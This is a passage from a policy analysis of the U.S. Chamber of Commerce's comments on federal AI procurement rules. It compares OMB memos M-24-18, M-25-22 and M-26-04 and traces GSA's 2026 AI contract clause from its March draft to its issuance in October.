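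| Testing | Vendors test against safety standards; agencies assess the use | Agencies evaluate rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI on their own data, or vendors report detailed results | Similar, but for AI contracts in general |
| Intellectual property | Protect vendors' data and weights | Define both sides' rights; bar vendors from training commercial models on agency data | Similar, but the ban covers nonpublic data and allows agencies to consent |
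| Vendor lock-in | Interoperable systems and access to various models | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer, clear prices and no fees for moving data out | Similar, but without the provision on fees for moving data out |
| AI a contractor uses incidentally | Not addressed | Exempt, but agencies should consider asking vendors to report proposed AI use | Exempt, but agencies must determine whether to require disclosure |

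OMB's policy on training data fell between the Chamber's position and full access. Young did not require vendors to hand over their data sets, and she tied the level of transparency to the risk of the use, as the Chamber had asked. But the eight categories included how the vendor selected and filtered the training data and how far the test data overlapped with it. Agencies could also request training logs detailed enough to reproduce or verify the training. Vendors of generative AI for general use across an agency had to document their data, the labor behind it, and the computing power they used.

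M-25-22 omits the eight categories and the passage on training logs. This brings it closer to the Chamber's position, but also means vendors may face different demands from different agencies. Vought tried to limit such differences on intellectual property and data ownership by saying that agencies should standardize their contracts in these areas when possible.

M-25-22 is also less specific on civil rights and harmful content. Under M-24-18, contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI had to require vendors, where appropriate, to give the government the results of tests for discrimination. Vendors of general-use generative AI had to make their best efforts to remove known child sexual abuse material from their training data. M-25-22 has no equivalent of either rule, though agencies must still consider civil rights risks and mitigate them as appropriate.

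The Chamber's letter is weakest on lock-in, where changing vendors becomes too difficult or expensive. OMB had asked about practices such as tying products together, charging customers to move their data elsewhere, and favoring a company's own services. The Chamber called for strong competition and interoperable systems but did not discuss these practices. M-25-22 suggests that agencies prefer vendors that don't tie products together or favor their own services. Data ownership and license terms became a larger dispute with GSA's 2026 contract clause.

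The Chamber also did not answer OMB's question about how agencies could find out whether service contractors already use AI. The question matters because both memos exempt AI that a contractor chooses on its own to use. If an agency hires a company to summarize medical records and the company decides to use a chatbot, M-25-22 does not govern that use. The chatbot, which the agency neither bought nor tested, could leave a diagnosis out of a disability claim.

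The minimum documentation that M-26-04 now requires for large language models resembles the Chamber's proposal. The acceptable use policy, summary cards and user resources contain much of the same information as the Chamber's four kinds of documentation, and vendors do not have to supply raw training data. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. M-25-22 also still applies, so an agency that buys a language model to sort disability claims can and should test it on the agency's own files.

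## The April 2026 letter on GSA's contract clause for AI

### The Chamber's requests in 2025

The Chamber asked for standard AI contract terms about five months before it objected to the ones GSA drafted. On October 27, 2025, it answered a White House request for advice on rules that hold back AI. Its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommended that OMB and GSA adopt standardized terms to speed up purchasing, reduce ambiguity and make agencies more consistent. The response did not suggest what the terms should contain.

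The Chamber urged OMB to follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and recommended it again in 2024, but in the April 2026 letter it wanted the framework revised to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It said that state legislation increasingly cites the framework as "a de facto regulatory baseline," and that this could entrench conflicting standards.

Companies have reason to worry when state laws make voluntary guidance mandatory. But the Chamber did not criticize any particular passage of the framework, and its main complaint about state laws was that they differ, which a common reference could reduce. The change was also limited. The Chamber asked for the framework to be revised, while it wanted the Biden administration's voluntary AI commitments formally dissolved. It still recommended that the Pentagon use AI security guidance from NIST.

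The Chamber also called for more transparency about how agencies use AI, although in 2023 it had asked OMB to limit the inventory of AI uses to high-risk ones.

The Chamber does not appear to have commented on M-24-10 or M-24-18 after OMB issued them, or on the memos that replaced them in April 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent recommendations for the AI Action Plan to the White House on March 14, 2025, during the review of Biden's AI policies. In the introduction, it endorsed Trump's January order and a risk-based approach to gaps in existing law, but did not mention OMB's memos. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, wrote to OMB that month about the revision of the memos. In June, Richards (2025) wrote to House leaders on the Chamber's behalf about a hearing on AI in the federal government. He asked for investment in government technology and a ten-year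 moratorium on state AI laws, but did not mention the new memos.

### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA released its draft clause on March 6, 2026, along with an update to its Multiple Award Schedule, the long-term contracts through which agencies order commercial products and services. GSA later extended the comment period to April 3, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

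GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), turned parts of OMB's guidance to agencies into duties for vendors. It cited M-25-22 for its definition of American AI. It also required vendors to supply any information an agency needed for an impact assessment under M-25-21.

The draft clause's "Unbiased AI Principles," which required AI to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, were its closest link to M-26-04. M-26-04 directs agencies to put such principles into contracts for large language models, but GSA's draft applied them to every AI system under the clause. That makes little sense for a model that only scores benefit claims, since it doesn't answer factual questions. The draft also let the government use its own benchmarks to test a vendor's system at any time. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor had violated the principles, the vendor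 had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

If asked, vendors also had to make commercial efforts to implement any AI directives that OMB issued during the contract. A future OMB memo could therefore have affected a vendor without a new negotiation. The Chamber did not object to this provision, even though it gave OMB more direct influence over companies than the memos alone did.

GSA did not explain its reasons in the draft, but many of the terms address clear risks. Agencies may give an AI system medical files or tax records, so the draft restricted human review of government data, barred vendors from training models on it, and required them to delete it when the contract ended. Vendors also had to report security incidents within 72 hours and make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to try a major new model before it replaced the old one. An agency could use that time to check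 whether the new model made different errors.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied on April 3 with its *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026). The Chamber endorsed responsible use of AI, data protection and the promotion of American AI, and agreed that agencies should be able to carry out their missions "without unnecessary constraints from industry." But it warned, without giving estimates, that the draft could limit competition, raise costs and discourage commercial vendors from selling to the government.

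### Which AI and which suppliers

The Chamber argued that the draft clause covered far too much software. Contracting officers would have to insert it in contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities," a phrase GSA did not define. Vendors would have to disclose every AI system they used in performing the contract. The Chamber feared that this would include AI features in ordinary office, personnel or accounting software, which a small contractor might not know about.

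The letter proposed two exclusions drawn from existing federal policy. The first, from the Advancing American AI Act, covers common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. The second, from M-25-22, covers AI that a contractor uses incidentally and at its own option.

This was one of the Chamber's strongest objections, because it identified a conflict with OMB's memo and offered wording to fix it. With the exclusions, however, the clause would give the agency no right to know when a contractor chose to use a chatbot on the agency's records. GSA could have kept a simple duty to disclose such uses while dropping the heavier obligations.

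The Chamber also objected that the draft made the prime contractor, the company that contracts directly with the government, responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance. A reseller might have to answer for a model it neither owned nor operated. The Chamber wanted suppliers to be accountable for their own systems.

A small reseller does have little power over a large AI developer. But the government usually has no contract with the developer, so it needs to either hold the prime contractor responsible or bind the developer in some other way, and the Chamber did not propose one.

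### Data, custom work and the license

Under the draft, the government would own everything it entered into an AI system, everything the system produced for it, and any "custom development" made specifically for it. The Chamber argued that these terms could extend to vendors' existing intellectual property, fine-tuned models and system logs.

The objection was only partly right. GSA had let vendors keep their base models, and had excluded both intellectual property that existed before the contract and technical data, such as processing times, if the data revealed nothing about government use. But it had included logs and metadata in general, as well as models fine-tuned for the government.

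The Chamber wanted the government to own only custom work that it had directed, funded and specified, and not modifications of commercial technology. If an agency paid a vendor to fine-tune a commercial model on its disability claims, the agency might not own the result under the Chamber's wording, since the result modifies a commercial model. Under GSA's draft, the agency would own the tuned model but might have little use for it after the contract, when its license to the underlying system would end. The ban on using the tuned model for other customers may protect the agency more than ownership would, since a model can reproduce passages from its training data.

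The Chamber also complained that vendors could not use government feedback to improve their products. The draft expressly barred this for feedback that included government data and confidential information. It gave the government ownership of all other feedback without making clear whether vendors could use it. For example, if a caseworker reported that a model confused two medical terms, the vendor could not be sure it was allowed to correct the error for all its customers.

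The Chamber also objected to the government's license to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose." It warned that agencies could use systems in ways they weren't designed or tested for, while vendors faced liability for the results. It also argued that the provision conflicted with commercial licenses and with federal rules on technology developed at private expense. It asked GSA to limit use to a system's documented capabilities and commercial terms.

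The point about untested uses is sound, and addressing it would protect the public as well as vendors. A model that sorts disability claims acceptably may be poor at detecting fraud, even though both uses are lawful. OMB's minimum practices would require an agency to test a new high-impact use, but they would not determine whether the vendor had agreed to it.

GSA's draft also prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies," though it did not require vendors to retrain their models. The Chamber did not discuss this rule, and its position is hard to infer. It favored following commercial terms, but those terms often restrict what customers may do, so following them would preserve some of the industry constraints that the Chamber said agencies should avoid.

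### Foreign AI and moving data

The draft allowed only American AI systems and prohibited components that non-U.S. entities had made, developed or controlled. M-25-22, by contrast, only tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI. The Chamber supported that goal but said the ban could exclude open-source software and other widely used components. It had warned in October 2025 that the origin of a model is hard to determine when people around the world contribute to it.

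The Chamber proposed restricting foreign AI based on risk, with waivers and a link to an existing defense law on supply chain threats. This would be more practical than banning all foreign components. The draft clause treated a published software library that anyone can inspect the same as a model that a foreign government can alter remotely, although they pose different risks.

The letter's longest objection concerned portability, the ability to move data to another system. The draft required open formats and interfaces, and barred proprietary technology that needed additional licenses or made the agency dependent on a vendor. It also required that agencies be able to export all their data, with enough information about its structure to rebuild it elsewhere.

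The Chamber called part of the clause "a de facto ban" on modern commercial software, which almost always includes proprietary components. It said that a full export from a large system was a major migration project, and that reconstructing the data would require vendors to reveal trade secrets. It proposed requiring at least one open or standard way to export data.

The draft did not prohibit all proprietary technology, though the Chamber implied that it did. Its ban on creating "vendor dependencies" was still broad enough to justify the concern. The Chamber's trade secrets argument is weaker, because GSA asked for the structure of the exported government data, which need not include the vendor's source code. If an agency cannot rebuild its records without that code, it is already locked in to the vendor, which is the problem GSA was trying to prevent. The Chamber's single export path would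 help only if it included the links between records, such as which medical report belongs to which claim.

### Secret tests and "ideological dogmas"

The Chamber objected to audits based on benchmarks that vendors could not see. Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, because a vendor could otherwise train its model to answer them. But under the draft, the government also did not have to explain its methods or share the results, so a vendor could be suspended after failing a test without being told what to fix.

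The draft also prohibited AI from manipulating responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion." The Chamber called the term "ideological dogmas" subjective and asked for objective criteria or narrower wording. It did not oppose the neutrality requirement or suggest criteria of its own.

The objection matters because a vendor could lose its contract and have to pay decommissioning costs if one official decided that an answer on hiring policy wasn't neutral, even if another official would disagree. A ban on secret instructions to favor a political party would be much easier to apply.

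The Chamber also asked whether GSA would add the clause to existing contracts and phase it in, and whether vendors could claim higher costs. It wanted incident reporting to match defense and cybersecurity rules. GSA had already partly addressed this by giving priority to the procedures of FedRAMP, the cloud security program, if they conflicted with the contract.

### Was the Chamber inconsistent?

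The Chamber asked for standard terms in October, but that did not commit it to accepting whatever GSA wrote. With standard terms, a company does not have to negotiate with each agency separately, but a bad term ends up in many contracts at once.

GSA's draft was not fully standard, because it allowed the parties to revise the paragraphs on data rights, privacy, portability and model changes in each order. Such revisions could have softened some of the terms the Chamber disliked most, but they could also have brought back the differences between agencies that the Chamber wanted to remove. The list of paragraphs open to revision did not include the provisions on foreign AI, suppliers and neutrality.

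The Chamber would have made its position clearer by drafting a complete alternative clause. It offered specific wording on scope, but on liability it mostly asked GSA to follow commercial practice. Commercial contracts vary, and vendors usually write them to limit their obligations.

### The revised clause of June 2026

GSA published a substantially revised draft on June 17, 2026, and invited comments until August 3. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), described its subject as the basic safeguarding of data in large language models. GSA attributed the revisions to concerns about the first draft, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Other groups had also commented, so the Chamber's influence on the revisions is uncertain.

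The table shows how the June draft dealt with the Chamber's main objections. It draws on comparisons by two law firms, Crowell & Moring (*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026) and Holland & Knight (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

| Subject | Chamber's request | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exclude embedded and incidental AI | Covers only language models that process government data; excludes models in common commercial products and incidental functions |
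| Ownership | Limit it to the government's own data and work it directed, funded and specified | Government still owns all inputs, outputs and custom work; vendors keep their "Background Data" |
| Suppliers | Make them accountable for their own systems | Sets duties for four types of supplier, which the prime contractor must pass on or have them confirm |
| License | Follow documented capabilities and commercial terms | Limited to the purposes of the contract or order and to commercially available features |
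| Foreign AI | Restrict it according to risk | Maximize use of U.S.-controlled models; incidental foreign components allowed if they pose no security or control risk |
| Portability | Require one open export path | Largely unchanged |
| Secret benchmarks | Follow commercial practice | Still secret, but the government must explain the basis for a finding that a vendor violated the neutrality principles |
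| "Ideological dogmas" | Objective criteria or narrower wording | Phrase kept, but without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion |

The Chamber got much of what it wanted on scope, the license and foreign AI. It got little on ownership and almost nothing on portability. The rule against refusals based on vendors' discretionary policies also remained.

The new exclusion for incidental AI resembles the one in M-25-22 but uses a different test. OMB exempts AI that a contractor uses at its own option, while GSA's June draft excludes a model whose function is "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured." Crowell & Moring noted that GSA did not define that phrase. The draft would probably cover a contractor that chose to summarize medical records with a chatbot, because summarizing is what the agency is paying for. That would close a gap in OMB's memo created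 by the exemption the Chamber had asked GSA to copy.

Because GSA's clause is limited to language models, it would not cover a conventional model that scores disability claims, no matter how sensitive the data. M-25-22 would still apply to the model's purchase, but the vendor would not have the clause's specific duties on data handling and incident reporting.

The June draft's neutrality provision prohibited vendors from intentionally introducing partisan judgments through training data, system prompts or other settings. This makes it clearer which actions GSA meant to prohibit, but not which judgments count as partisan. The draft did give vendors better protection against sudden penalties. They would owe decommissioning costs only if they failed to correct a problem after written notice, and each contract would cap the amount.

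Other parts of the revision were stricter. The March draft allowed human access to government data when strictly necessary, while the June draft called for automated processing and technical controls that prevent staff from viewing the data. The June draft also required prime contractors to report known violations by their suppliers within 72 hours. Letson and colleagues advised companies to check whether their systems could meet the new requirements and to budget for changes.

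Industry groups and companies still had objections. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and the new approach to foreign ownership, but called the duties for suppliers unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer may have no contract with the company that uses its model, and so no reason to accept the government's terms. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major concerns, including the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). It is unclear whether the Chamber filed comments again by the August 3 deadline.

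### The clause in force

By October 1, 2026, GSA had issued the clause as a *deviation*, which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing regulation without first completing formal rulemaking. GSA had incorporated some of the public comments, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, so the binding text may differ from the June draft.

The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026). It provides for notice of model changes, access to successor models, and testing by the buyer. An agency that uses a language model to sort disability claims could therefore test a new version on its own files before relying on it.

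Will (2026) reported in *'Hallelujah'* that some earlier commenters were relieved by the issued clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. The formal rulemaking should give the Chamber another chance to press its objections.
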